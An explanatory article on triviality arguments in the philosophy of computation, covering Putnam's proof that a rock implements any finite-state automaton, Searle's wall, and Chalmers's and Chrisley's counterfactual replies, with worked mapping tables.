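# Triviality arguments about implementation: does every physical system implement every abstract model?

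## What it means for a physical system to implement an abstract model

In the philosophy of computation, a physical system implements an abstract model when the system's states and changes mirror the model's. A pocket calculator implements a procedure for adding, a laptop implements the programs it is running, and many cognitive scientists hold that a brain implements some computation. A triviality argument is an argument that, on a given definition of implementation, almost any system implements almost any model. If such an argument is sound, the claim that a brain implements a particular program may well be true, but the same claim is also true of a rock, so it carries almost no information. Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave the best-known arguments of this kind in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most replies propose a stricter definition of implementation.

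*Computational Implementation* (2016) describes computational models as abstract entities, which have no location in space or time and take no part in causal interactions. A physical system such as a laptop does have a location and causal effects, so we need a definition of what it means for such a system to implement a model. Mathematicians can prove a great deal about abstract machines without addressing this question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* places it outside the mathematical theory of computation. Most answers start from a map between the physical system and the abstract model.

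### States, models and traces

A microstate is a total state of a system that fixes its physical makeup in perfect detail. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, uses Putnam's term "maximal" state for the same thing. A laptop that shows the same page at noon and at 12:01 is almost certainly in a different microstate each time, because heat and charge have moved in the meantime.

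An abstract model leaves nearly all of that out. It has a set of states and a rule for getting from one to the next. The simplest kind in this literature is the finite-state automaton (FSA), which has finitely many states and a table giving the next state for each. Each state is a bare label with no inner structure, fully specified by the table. The table for an automaton that toggles between states A and B has only two lines, one taking A to B and the other taking B to A.

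Some automata also take inputs and produce outputs. Their tables have one line for every pair of state and input, which gives the next state and the output. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, mentions that people model parking ticket dispensers and traffic light controllers this way, without regard to the details of their inner workings. A dispenser in the state "waiting" that receives a coin might go to "paid" and print a ticket; if it receives nothing, it stays in "waiting" and prints nothing.

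A trace is the sequence of states that an automaton passes through on one run. The toggling automaton, started in A, produces the trace ABABABA over seven moments. A trace usually contains less information than the table. Chalmers gives the example of an automaton whose table also includes the lines C to D and D to E. If it starts in A, it produces the same trace and never enters C, D or E. So a match between a physical system and a trace does not determine which automaton, if any, the system implements.

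### The simple mapping account

A micro-to-macro map, or "map" for short, is a function from microstates to the states of an abstract or coarser model. It normally sends many microstates to one model state, so it sorts the microstates into groups and labels each group. Such sorting is hard to avoid because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary physical descriptions, such as systems of differential equations, generally ascribe uncountably many states to a system, while an ordinary computational description ascribes at most countably many. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) describes the map both as a grouping of physical states matched one-to-one with formal states and as a function defined on fully specific physical states. These descriptions are equivalent because each group is the set of microstates that the function sends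 to one formal state.

Putnam put forward the earliest definition of implementation along these lines in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. Write next(x) for the microstate that follows microstate x, and step(s) for the model state that follows s in the table. A system implements a model if there is some map f such that

f(next(x)) = step(f(x))

for every microstate x that the system passes through, except the last one if the period under study has an end. The equation compares two routes to the same place. On the left, the system runs for one moment and then f supplies the label. On the right, f supplies the label straight away and the model's table gives the next one. The map is acceptable if the two routes always agree. For an automaton with inputs, next and step each take an input as well, and the map has to translate the inputs too.

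We can illustrate the equation with a counter that cycles through the readings 0, 1, 2 and 3, which we treat as its only microstates. The model is an automaton that alternates between states A and B. One candidate map sends even readings to A and odd readings to B. Another, the low/high map, sends 0 and 1 to A and 2 and 3 to B.

| x | next(x) | Even/odd: f(next(x)) | Even/odd: step(f(x)) | Low/high: f(next(x)) | Low/high: step(f(x)) |
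|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B | B | A | B |
| 1 | 2 | A | A | B | B |
| 2 | 3 | B | B | B | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | A | A | A |

The even/odd map satisfies the equation in every row, so the counter implements the toggle. The low/high map fails at 0, because the counter moves to 1 and so stays in A when the model requires B, and it fails again at 2. No other two-state table without inputs would work with the low/high map, because such a table allows only one next state for A. The map assigns both 0 and 1 to A, but 0 is followed by 1, which is also in A, and 1 is followed by 2, which is in B.

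Only two of the sixteen ways to label the four readings A or B satisfy the equation. These are the even/odd map and the same map with the labels swapped. Once 0 has a label, the toggle determines the labels of 1, 2 and 3.

The low/high map does work, however, if each step of the model lasts for two ticks of the counter. Then 0 goes to 2 and 1 goes to 3, so A always goes to B, and 2 and 3 go back to 0 and 1, so B always goes to A. We therefore have to choose how to pair moments as well as states. Chalmers similarly asks whether a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, makes one transition or two when it writes a symbol and then moves the head. The 2012 paper treats such decisions as somewhat arbitrary and holds that little depends on them.

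The equation rules out some mappings. Suppose that the model cycles through three states, from P to Q to R and back to P. No map from the counter's readings to these states satisfies the equation. If 0 is labelled P, then 1 must be Q, 2 must be R and 3 must be P again. The next reading must then be Q, but it is 0, which is already labelled P. Starting from Q or R leads to the same clash. The counter is hard to map because it has few microstates and keeps returning to them. A system that never returned to an earlier microstate would never produce such a clash, because each new microstate could be given whatever label the model required.

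### Causal models and interventions

The simple mapping account concerns only which states follow which. Several of the stricter definitions also concern what would happen if something were different, which is usually described with a causal model. A causal model consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a rule for each variable that gives its value as a function of others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who calls this a structural model, traces the idea to the econometrics of the 1940s and 1950s. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the example of a small circuit with four inputs and three gates. Each gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate B1 compares inputs A1 and A2, gate B2 compares A3 and A4, and gate C compares B1 with B2. When all four inputs are 0, all three gates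 give 1. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its own rule, and the variables that depend on it then take the values their rules give. Holding B2 at 0 changes C to 0, because B1 and B2 now differ, but leaves A3 and A4 unchanged.

A causal model can be used to work out whether "what if" claims are true and what effects interventions would have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. Any suitable causal process from outside the system counts as an intervention, and according to the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, the notion has no essential connection with human action.

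Automata fit this format easily. The counter becomes a causal model with one variable for each tick, and each variable depends on the one before it. If something knocks the display from 0 to 2, the next reading is 3. A film of the counter shows 0, 1, 2, 3 in the same order, and the even/odd map satisfies the equation for the film as well as for the counter. But painting a 2 over the first frame doesn't change the second. Geiger and colleagues base their own definition of implementation, causal abstraction, on this kind of difference. Their definition requires interventions on the detailed system to have the effects that the simpler model predicts.

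### What depends on the choice of map

Much of the philosophical interest in implementation comes from the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind. Chalmers calls this the thesis of computational sufficiency and takes it to underlie the belief that artificial intelligence is possible. If the thesis is true, a loose definition of implementation implies that things we don't think of as having minds have them. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes two consequences of combining the thesis with the claim that every system implements every computation. The first is that rocks, chairs and planets would have the kind of cognition that people have. The second is that a single human brain would implement infinitely many computations, each sufficient for a separate mind, although its owner seems to have only one. A definition of implementation that excludes rocks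 does not automatically avoid the second consequence.

The debate continues and now includes consciousness in AI systems. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) discuss Lerchner's example of a single voltage curve that can stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or a series of stock prices, depending on the labels. They accept that if anyone may choose the labels freely, any system computes anything, and consciousness would then depend on an observer. They reply by separating interpretation from implementation. Reading a certain voltage in a transistor as "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens the next gate depends on the device. The same distinction applies in a modest form to the counter, whose readings alternate between even and odd whether by convention we call the even ones "A" or "B".

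The problem also arises for neural networks, where far less is hidden. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number, called its activation, from numbers in the previous layer. To say that the network runs an algorithm is to say that some map takes its activations to the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that implements the circuit of equality gates described above. Two units in its first hidden layer together implement gate B1. One computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each gives 0 where the result would be negative. Neither unit alone shows whether the inputs are equal, so the map uses both and assigns B1 the value 1 exactly when the two activations match.

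That map is easy to describe, and the network was built to have it. For a trained network, researchers have to search for a map, and the more kinds of map they allow, the weaker the evidence a successful one provides. A neuroscientist who disputes what a brain computes can hope that better recordings will settle the matter. Anyone with access to a network's weights can already record and change every activation, so the remaining dispute is largely about which maps are admissible. Geiger and colleagues add that loose constraints on maps may allow too many claims about what a network represents, since on many theories a part of a system gets its content from its role in the algorithm.

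The choice of map also matters when an agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is, is defined on the states of an old model. When the agent comes to believe that another model is more accurate, it has to translate its utility function into the new model's terms. If the new model has finer states, an obvious way to do this is to map them to the coarser ones and give each fine state the utility of its corresponding coarse state. Suppose that an agent values A at 1 and B at 0, then learns that the world is really the four-state counter. Under the even/odd map it should want the readings 0 and 2, but with the labels exchanged it should want 1 and 3. Both maps satisfy the equation perfectly, so exchanging the labels can reverse the agent's preferences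 even if it makes no difference to a theory of computation.

### Is "some map" too permissive?

The simple mapping account places no limit on f beyond the equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the morning sun whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock passes through the sequence 0101. On the simple mapping account, it therefore implements an automaton that toggles between two states, though nothing in the rock toggles and its temperature rises only because the sun heats it.

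Schweizer defends the simple account because it is so liberal. On this view, computation is a mathematical tool like set theory or topology. Nobody lays down in advance which physical things a differential equation may describe, and likewise people can apply a computational description wherever it is useful. They don't apply one to a rock because it isn't useful there. Chalmers rejects the simple account but accepts that every physical system implements the automaton with a single state, that most implement the two-state cycle, and that a machine running one complex program also implements many simpler ones. Chalmers thinks this doesn't make implementation empty, as long as no system implements everything.

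A rock that toggles for four moments is therefore tolerable, perhaps even expected. A rock that implements the program of a human mind would be harder to accept, but the equation alone does not obviously rule out a suitably contrived map for that as well. Is the existence of some map too weak a condition for implementation, and if so, which maps should count?

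## The case that every system implements every model

In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss gave the example of a pail of water standing in the sun. As Shagrir reports it, his point was that the pail implements the functional organisation of a human being if its states are sorted suitably. A functional organisation is the pattern of relations among inputs, inner states and outputs, regardless of the material. Geiger and colleagues, who cite Mark Sprevak on the subject, regard the pail as an early triviality argument. William Lycan, who was giving the talk at which Hinckfuss raised the example, took it to mean that the motions in the water might, by luck, match a human organisation for a while. On Lycan's reading, most pails implement nothing of interest most of the time, whereas every pail implements a human organisation if the match depends only on a free choice of how to sort the states.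 Putnam later tried to prove that the match doesn't require luck.

### Putnam's theorem

In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offers a proof that every ordinary open system realizes, or implements, every finite-state automaton without inputs and outputs. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes the claim that any such system will realize any number of steps of any such automaton within any stretch of time that divides into that many parts.

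Putnam starts from two physical principles. The first, noncyclical behaviour, is that an ordinary system is in different microstates at different times. He holds this because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock reaches every such system and keeps changing it. Chalmers accepts the principle with a small reservation, since signals from several sources might cancel out and leave a system cycling. He adds that Putnam's result would still be strong if it covered only systems that never repeat. The second principle, physical continuity, is roughly that physical fields vary continuously, except perhaps at scattered points. Putnam needs it only when he turns to causation.

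According to the noncyclical principle, a rock never returns to an earlier microstate, so the obstacle that stopped the four-reading counter from implementing a three-state cycle does not arise.

Putnam's example is a system such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, together with the automaton that toggles between A and B. He cuts the period into seven one-minute intervals. All the microstates that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to but not including 12:01 form the region s1, those from 12:01 up to 12:02 form s2, and so on to s7. These are regions of phase space, an abstract space with one point for each possible microstate. Because each interval includes its first instant but not its last, the rock is in exactly one region at any time. Because the rock never repeats a microstate, no two regions overlap. Putnam then defines two larger states as disjunctions, which means that he joins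 regions with "or":

a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

The map sends every microstate in a to A and every microstate in b to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which the map turns into the trace ABABABA. If one step of the model lasts one minute, the equation of the simple mapping account, f(next(x)) = step(f(x)), holds for every microstate x that the rock is in before 12:06. After that there is no next interval to check.

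The construction also works for models other than the toggle. With different labels, the same rock over the same seven minutes implements the cycle from P to Q to R, which the counter could not implement.

| Interval | Region | Label for the toggle | Label for the three-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | A | R |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | B | P |
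| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | A | Q |
| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | B | R |
| 12:06–12:07 | s7 | A | P |

For a longer run, we only need to divide the time into shorter intervals. To get a million steps of some automaton, we write down the million states that its table prescribes, divide the seven minutes into a million intervals and label the intervals with those states in order. The proof works the same way whether the automaton has two states or as many as a human brain would need.

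Some critics object that Putnam's states change with time. Chalmers thinks they have misread the proof, and he seems to be right. Times only help pick out which microstates belong to state a. Similarly, "everyone who was in the shop before noon" picks out a group whose membership doesn't change in the afternoon. A more promising objection is that a and b are arbitrary collections of microstates with nothing in common, but anyone who makes it needs a way to tell natural groupings from arbitrary ones.

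### From sequence to causation

So far b has merely come after a. That is enough for the simple mapping account, but Putnam wanted to meet a stricter standard, on which being in a must cause the rock to go into b. He argues that it does by imagining a mathematically omniscient observer, who can work out any consequence of the available information.

Suppose the observer learns that the rock is in a at 12:02:30. This alone does not identify the rock's microstate, because a contains four minutes' worth of microstates. Suppose the observer also learns the boundary condition at that moment, meaning the physical conditions at the rock's surface. Putnam argues that the observer can then use the principle of continuity to deduce exactly which microstate the rock is in. Given the boundary conditions at later times and the laws of nature, the observer can also deduce how the rock evolves, including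 that it enters s4, which is part of b, at 12:03. Being in a, together with the surroundings and the laws, therefore determines that b comes next. Putnam takes this to be the causal relation that implementation requires.

It is fairly reasonable for the argument to rely on the rock's surroundings, because everyday causes also produce their effects only in suitable surroundings. We say that striking a match causes it to light, although the match also needs oxygen and a dry head. The weak point is the phrase "at later times", because an observer who knows everything that will act on the rock between 12:03 and 12:04 already has part of the answer. Chalmers rejects the argument on this ground, since he requires a transition to hold in other surroundings as well.

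Putnam also anticipated an objection based on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. On David Lewis's 1973 analysis of causation, the rock's being in state a causes it to enter state b only if it would not have entered b had it not been in a. Putnam replies that Lewis evaluates counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds for similarity, and that "possible world" and "similarity" are both vaguer than the notion we set out to explain. He does not try to show that the rock passes Lewis's test. His reply has some force against Lewis, but less against critics who require lawful transitions without appealing to similarity between worlds.

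### Inputs, outputs and behaviourism

Putnam accepts that the theorem cannot cover automata that respond to the world, as minds do. An inner state may correspond to any collection of microstates, but our purposes usually restrict what may count as an input or an output. A rock that receives a coin prints no ticket, however we label its internal states. He therefore claims only that, for these automata, any physical system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements the automaton, and so has its inner organisation too.

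The construction barely changes. The system again passes through distinct physical states, and we label each one with the automaton's state at that point, which the earlier states and inputs determine. Chalmers gives an example that shows how strong the result is. One automaton outputs zero whatever it receives. Another receives a number, exhaustively tests whether it is prime, and outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the answer. Nobody could tell them apart from outside. Suppose we give the number 7 to a device built only to output zeros. The prime tester would go through states such as "try 2", "try 3" and eventually "prime", so we label the device's first state "try 2", its next state "try 3", and so on. On Putnam's construction, the device has then tested whether 7 is prime.

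This is a problem for functionalism, the view that having a mental state is a matter of having the right functional organisation. Functionalists wanted to improve on behaviourism, according to which having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine with a lookup table that lists an output for every possible series of inputs. The machine could behave just as a person does, so a behaviourist would have to credit it with the same mind. A functionalist can reply that its inner organisation is wrong. But if Putnam is right, this reply fails, because everything that behaves like a person also has a person's functional organisation. Putnam concludes that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism".

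Shagrir explains why a functionalist cannot easily escape by being strict about inputs and outputs. If inputs and outputs are abstract, so that anything with the right role may count as one, we can treat them much like inner states, and the original theorem threatens to return. If they have to be particular physical organs, this excludes the rock, which has no eyes or hands. But then the rock differs from a person only in lacking those organs, whereas the functionalist wanted the difference to lie in the complexity of what goes on inside.

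Chalmers adds another route to the same conclusion, which Putnam does not mention and which needs no peculiar groupings. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common, simpler automaton with those dependencies. For the two zero-producing automata, the simpler one needs only one state, because the output never varies. Many people would also find plausible the principle that if a system implements both a simple automaton and a more elaborate one that contains it, and the simple one is sufficient for the system's behaviour, then the system's cognitive properties come from the simple one. The rest is detail about how the system produces that behaviour. Together, the theorem and the principle imply that two systems with the same behaviour have the same cognitive properties. The maps here respect every line of the automaton's table,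 so requiring lawful transitions does not block the argument. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist must give up either the principle or the idea that minds are finite-state automata, and he rejects the second.

### Searle's wall

Searle (1990) reaches a similar conclusion, without a proof, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He reused much of it in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He begins with Alan Turing's definition of a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer is unlikely to contain actual 0s, 1s or a tape. In practice, an object counts as a computer if we can treat some of its features as 0s and 1s, and defenders of the computational view of the mind accept that these can be features of nearly anything. Block describes logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive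 scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagines a group of pigeons trained to peck so that they work as a Turing machine.

Searle objects that the definition of a computer requires only that we can assign 0s and 1s to something, whereas a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. We can assign 0s and 1s to any object, so on this definition the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are all digital computers. He adds that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall is running every other program too, including any that the brain runs.

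In his 1990 address, Searle claims that for any program there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. Read literally, this is harmless, since the object that implements WordStar could be a computer with WordStar installed. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* attributes a stronger version to Searle, which covers any program and any sufficiently complex object. The wall example illustrates this stronger version.

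Searle does not construct the mapping from the wall to WordStar. Putnam's method could supply part of it by labelling successive microstates of the wall with the states that WordStar passes through in one session. But WordStar responds to keystrokes and the wall has no keyboard, so Putnam's theorem shows at most that the wall matches a single session whose keystrokes are fixed in advance. Showing that the wall implements the whole program requires a further argument.

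Searle writes that it is "probably possible to block the result" of universal implementation with a tighter definition of computation. He mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, which suggests that such a definition would emphasise causal relations among program states, the ability to program and control the mechanism, and the mechanism's place in the real world. He also says that we ought to respect the view of programmers and engineers that the result is a quirk of Turing's definitions.

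Searle thinks none of this addresses the deeper problem, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. Syntax here means the formal arrangement of symbols, apart from their meaning. A wall has mass whether or not anyone takes an interest in it, but according to him a mark or a voltage is a symbol only for someone who uses it as one. He compares computers with chairs. We might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only relative to people who sat on them. Similarly, he allows that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a computer's run of vi, a text editor. In his view, the brain would not be computing until somebody gave the pattern a computational interpretation.

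*Searle's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs Searle as inferring that syntax is not intrinsic to physics from the claim that we can view anything as a rule-governed manipulator of symbols. If that were his whole argument, a definition of implementation that excluded walls would defeat it. But Searle argues separately that syntax depends on an observer, so his opponents need a separate reply.

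Searle concedes that we could discover a pattern in the brain with the same structure as a running program, without anyone having to interpret it. If that structure is causal, the brain meets the requirements of most definitions of implementation. Searle can reserve the word "computation" for patterns that somebody interprets, but cognitive scientists could then restate their theory in terms of the patterns. He foresees this and answers that a pattern as such has no causal powers beyond those of the material, so it explains nothing about how the brain works. This is a substantial claim about explanation, and his example of the wall does not support it.

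He also points out that a computer from a shop has a user who supplies the interpretation, and asks who the user of a brain is supposed to be. Here he assumes that computation needs a user, which his opponents deny.

Searle states the conclusion with varying strength. In the address, he says that nobody could ever discover that something is intrinsically a digital computer. In The New York Review of Books, he says only that nobody has yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are "intrinsically" digital computers, and he allows that somebody might. In *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, Schweizer and Jablonski (2013) side with the stronger version and hold that whether a system realizes an abstract procedure depends only on how an observer describes the system. They extend the triviality argument to dynamical systems, the models that some researchers prefer to computational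 ones for explaining thought. If Schweizer and Jablonski are right, replacing programs with dynamical systems would not solve the problem for a theory of the mind.

### What each argument needs

These arguments support claims of very different strength, and the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some" matters. Putnam's theorem is that for every system and every automaton, there is some map under which the system implements the automaton. The map depends on the automaton. With the toggle labels from the table, for example, the rock does not implement the three-state cycle. The supply of maps is unlimited, but the theorem threatens a theory of the mind only if every map counts.

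*Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* (2022), a conference abstract, also distinguishes two problems. A definition of implementation may trivialise the question of whether a system computes at all, or the question of which computation it performs. The solar system and the state of Kansas illustrate the first problem, and the wall that runs every program at once illustrates the second. Chalmers's definition, which lets every system implement the one-state automaton, has only the first problem.

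| Claim | What the system needs | What the definition has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Every ordinary open system implements every automaton without inputs and outputs (Putnam) | It never repeats a microstate | Any grouping of microstates, and a match on the actual run only |
| Every system with the right behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour (Putnam) | The right input-output dependencies, and inner states that do not repeat | The same freedom for inner states, but not for inputs and outputs |
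| Every sufficiently complex object implements every program (Searle) | Enough molecular movement to contain the pattern | Any description under which the pattern matches |
| Many systems implement several automata at once (Chalmers, Shagrir) | Causal structure that fits more than one automaton | Nothing unusual |

The first three claims require very little of the physical world. For the toggle, the rock only needs to have enough different microstates in a row, and its composition, layout and internal workings are irrelevant. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a related point against Bertrand Russell, that a collection with enough members can be given almost any structure. Geiger and colleagues attribute the ease of the classic arguments to the assumptions that the model's states have no inner parts and that the definition requires very little of the map.

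Some authors still defend the universal claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) builds on Putnam and starts from the premise that, given an appropriate map, we can interpret any physical system as implementing a given computation for a finite time. It argues that if computational structure alone determined consciousness, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy could all be conscious, which is absurd, so computational structure does not determine consciousness. The premise holds as long as it concerns only how we can interpret a system over a limited period, and the theorem supports it for automata without inputs. But the conclusion about consciousness requires that a system really implements whatever we can interpret it as implementing, which critics of Putnam deny.

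The claim that many systems implement several automata is harder to dismiss, because it does not rely on arbitrary maps. For example, a computer can run two programs at once. Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few systems implement the sort of automaton that might suffice for a mind, but argues that some of those few could implement several such automata at once.

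## The counterfactual reply: transitions must be lawful

Putnam's map fits only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07. The line from A to B in an automaton's table applies whenever the automaton is in A, so Chalmers demands an equally general regularity in the physical system. If the system is in a state that the map labels A, it must go into a state that the map labels B, however it reached the first state. He calls this kind of requirement a strong conditional, and he leaves open whether it should allow exceptions for extraordinary surroundings. He models the requirement on laws of nature. If two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some oddity in their environment, we would not call that the law of gravity.

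Roughly, a physical system then implements an automaton without inputs if there is a map f from the system's physical states onto the automaton's states such that, for every line P → Q in the table, if the system is in a state that f maps to P, this causes it to go into a state that f maps to Q.

"Onto" means that at least one physical state maps to each state of the automaton. The simple mapping account's equation, f(next(x)) = step(f(x)), must now hold for every labeled physical state, including those the system never enters.

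### How the rock fails

At 12:02:30 the rock is in region s3, which belongs to state a, and at 12:03, in its actual surroundings, it enters s4, which belongs to b. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled a little and might well have ended up in a microstate outside both a and b. Putnam can hardly call this far-fetched, because his argument that the rock never repeats a microstate depends on the rock being open to every outside influence. That openness also makes the transition from a to b unreliable.

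Chalmers replies that it doesn't help to count the rock as being in b if it is there at the first instant of the minute, because the same rule would then apply to a. The rock could count as having been in a even if a disturbance just after the start of a's minute kept it out of b altogether.

This is also why Putnam's omniscient observer may not use the boundary conditions of the following minute. Putnam must show that being in state a, together with the laws and perhaps the surroundings at the time, determines what comes next. If we also fix whatever reaches the rock's surface between 12:03 and 12:04, no outside disturbance is left to upset the prediction. Chalmers finds this no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's state during the next minute, its state during that minute will be fixed.

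Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, traces the problem to Putnam's notion of causation. Putnam takes this notion from mathematical physics and gives an example that shows how little it requires. Smith drops a stone on a glass, and his face twitches at the same moment. Suppose that the boundary conditions allow only two courses of events, one with both the stone and the twitch and one with neither. An omniscient physicist could then predict the broken glass from the twitch just as well as from the stone, and the two relations would be indistinguishable in the equations. Putnam concedes that common sense is in some respects more reasonable here. Chrisley thinks that a notion of causation must separate the stone from the twitch, so Putnam's isn't really one. At most, he says, Putnam has shown that computation is as widespread as causation, so anyone who sees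 less causation in the world will also see less computation.

Chrisley wants the stricter notion because we use computational descriptions to make predictions. If a laptop is running a word processor, we know roughly what will happen when somebody presses a key tomorrow. Putnam's labels only cover the rock until 12:07. To describe it as still toggling after that, we would have to wait, see which microstates it passes through in the next minute, and label those B. The description would always fit, but we could never use it to predict anything about the rock.

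The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the unused lines of a table. For example, we can add the line E → A to the earlier toggling automaton whose table also has the lines C → D and D → E. Putnam's construction labels only the microstates that the rock passes through, so no microstate has the label C. We could pick some microstates that the rock never enters and call them C, but we would have no reason to expect a rock in one of them to move on to a D. On the weak reading of "if" that logicians call the material conditional, "if the rock is in C, it goes into D" is true simply because the rock is never in C. The rock then satisfies the line C → D, but so does anything else that is never in C. Chalmers therefore insists on reading the conditional as a claim about what would happen if the rock were in C.

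Putnam dismissed counterfactual tests because they depend on comparing possible worlds for similarity. Strong conditionals need no such comparison, since they cover all or most situations in which the system is in state a, whether or not these resemble the actual one. Chrisley adds that Putnam cannot easily object to possibilities in general, because Putnam's own notion of causation refers to a system's "possible trajectories".

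### A clock and a dial

Chalmers himself shows that a fairly simple physical system can satisfy every strong conditional for an automaton without inputs, so the reply is less decisive than it first looks.

One piece of equipment is a clock, meaning any part of a system that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, a part that has as many settings as we need and stays where somebody puts it. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock. The clock also removes the need for Putnam's principle that ordinary systems never repeat a microstate, a principle Chrisley doubts. A device that flips between two states each time a signal arrives would repeat itself constantly, unless each signal somehow carried its own timestamp.

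The claim is that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. In the proof, [i, j] is the state in which the clock reads i and the dial is at j, and time is divided into steps for simplicity. At each step the clock advances by one and the dial stays put, so [i, j] is always followed by [i+1, j].

We label [1, 1] with the automaton's starting state, [2, 1] with the state that the table puts next, [3, 1] with the one after that, and so on along the clock. If some state of the automaton has not come up, we label [1, 2] with it and follow the table again from there. If any states are still left, we do the same with the dial at 3, and so on. Each new setting covers at least one more of the automaton's finitely many states, so the procedure ends. For the automaton with the lines A → B, B → A, C → D, D → E and E → A, two settings are enough.

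| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | A | B |

State A covers [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1] and [4, 2], and each of these is followed by a state labelled B. (For [5, 1], that state lies just beyond the table.) The same check works for the other letters, because we chose each label according to the one before it. If the dial is in fact at 1, the system never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2 when the clock read 1, the system would have been in C and would have gone on to D. Changes in the surroundings don't matter, since neither the clock nor the dial responds to them.

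The proof has one gap, because nothing guarantees that the system goes on to a state with the right label after the clock reaches its last state. Chalmers fills this gap by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he considers fairly realistic for continuous systems.

Chalmers concludes that Putnam's result survives in only slightly weaker form, and he attributes this to the model's lack of inputs. In an automaton without inputs, every state has exactly one successor. From any starting point it follows a single path that ends in a loop, and its whole state table consists of a few such paths, some of which may join. A clock can supply a path and a dial can select among paths, so a system needs only a clock and a dial to implement the automaton. A person's behavior also depends on inputs, since someone who hears a different question gives a different answer. Chalmers remarks that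 a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

But someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed may be unable to take in or send out anything, and still has a mind. Chalmers answers that the inputs in such a case are stimulations of the optic nerve or visual cortex. These rarely occur, but if one did, the person's inner state would change in interesting ways. In effect, he moves the boundary of the system inward, past the damaged senses.

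### A memory of inputs

If the automaton takes inputs, there is a strong conditional for every pair of state and input. A system in a state labelled S that receives an input labelled I must produce the output and enter the next state that the table gives for that pair, whether or not the pair ever comes up. Putnam's construction guarantees this only for the pairs that do come up. Chrisley compares a program that calculates spacecraft trajectories, used on just three occasions, with a lookup table that contains only those three answers. Their inputs and outputs agree over that period, and on Putnam's view they do not differ computationally, even though only the program could answer a new question.

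A clock and a dial can't fix this, because a clock moves to the same next state whatever the input. We also can't assign labels as freely as before, because two different pairs of state and input may lead to the same physical state, and the table may require a different label for that state in each case.

Chalmers avoids the clash by adding an input memory, a part of the system that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. He shows that a system with a dial and an input memory implements every automaton that has the same input-output dependencies as the system.

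Write [j, i1, …, in] for the state in which the dial is at j and the memory holds the inputs i1 to in. Label [1], where the list is still empty, with the automaton's starting state. Label every longer list with the state that the automaton would reach from there after those inputs. In symbols,

f([1, i1, …, in, i]) = step(f([1, i1, …, in]), i).

No two histories lead to the same physical state, so no state needs two labels. If the automaton has states that no history reaches, we label [2] with one of them, build another tree, and repeat until every state has a place. The strong conditionals now hold because, whatever state the system is in and whatever input arrives, the memory adds the input to its list, and the new list already has the label that the table requires. The outputs are correct because we assumed that the system has the right input-output dependencies under all inputs, including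 those that never arrive.

Now return to the automaton that always outputs zero and the one that tests numbers for primality but outputs zero regardless. Take a device built only to output zeros and give it a dial and a memory. Suppose that the prime tester starts in the state "ready", receives a number and then blanks, and tries each smaller number from 2 upwards as a divisor. These are some of the labels:

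| Inputs in memory | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Ready |
| 7 | Testing 7, try 2 |
| 7, then one blank | Testing 7, try 3 |
| 7, then five blanks | 7 is prime |
| 9 | Testing 9, try 2 |
| 9, then one blank | Testing 9, try 3 |
| 9, then two blanks | 9 is not prime |

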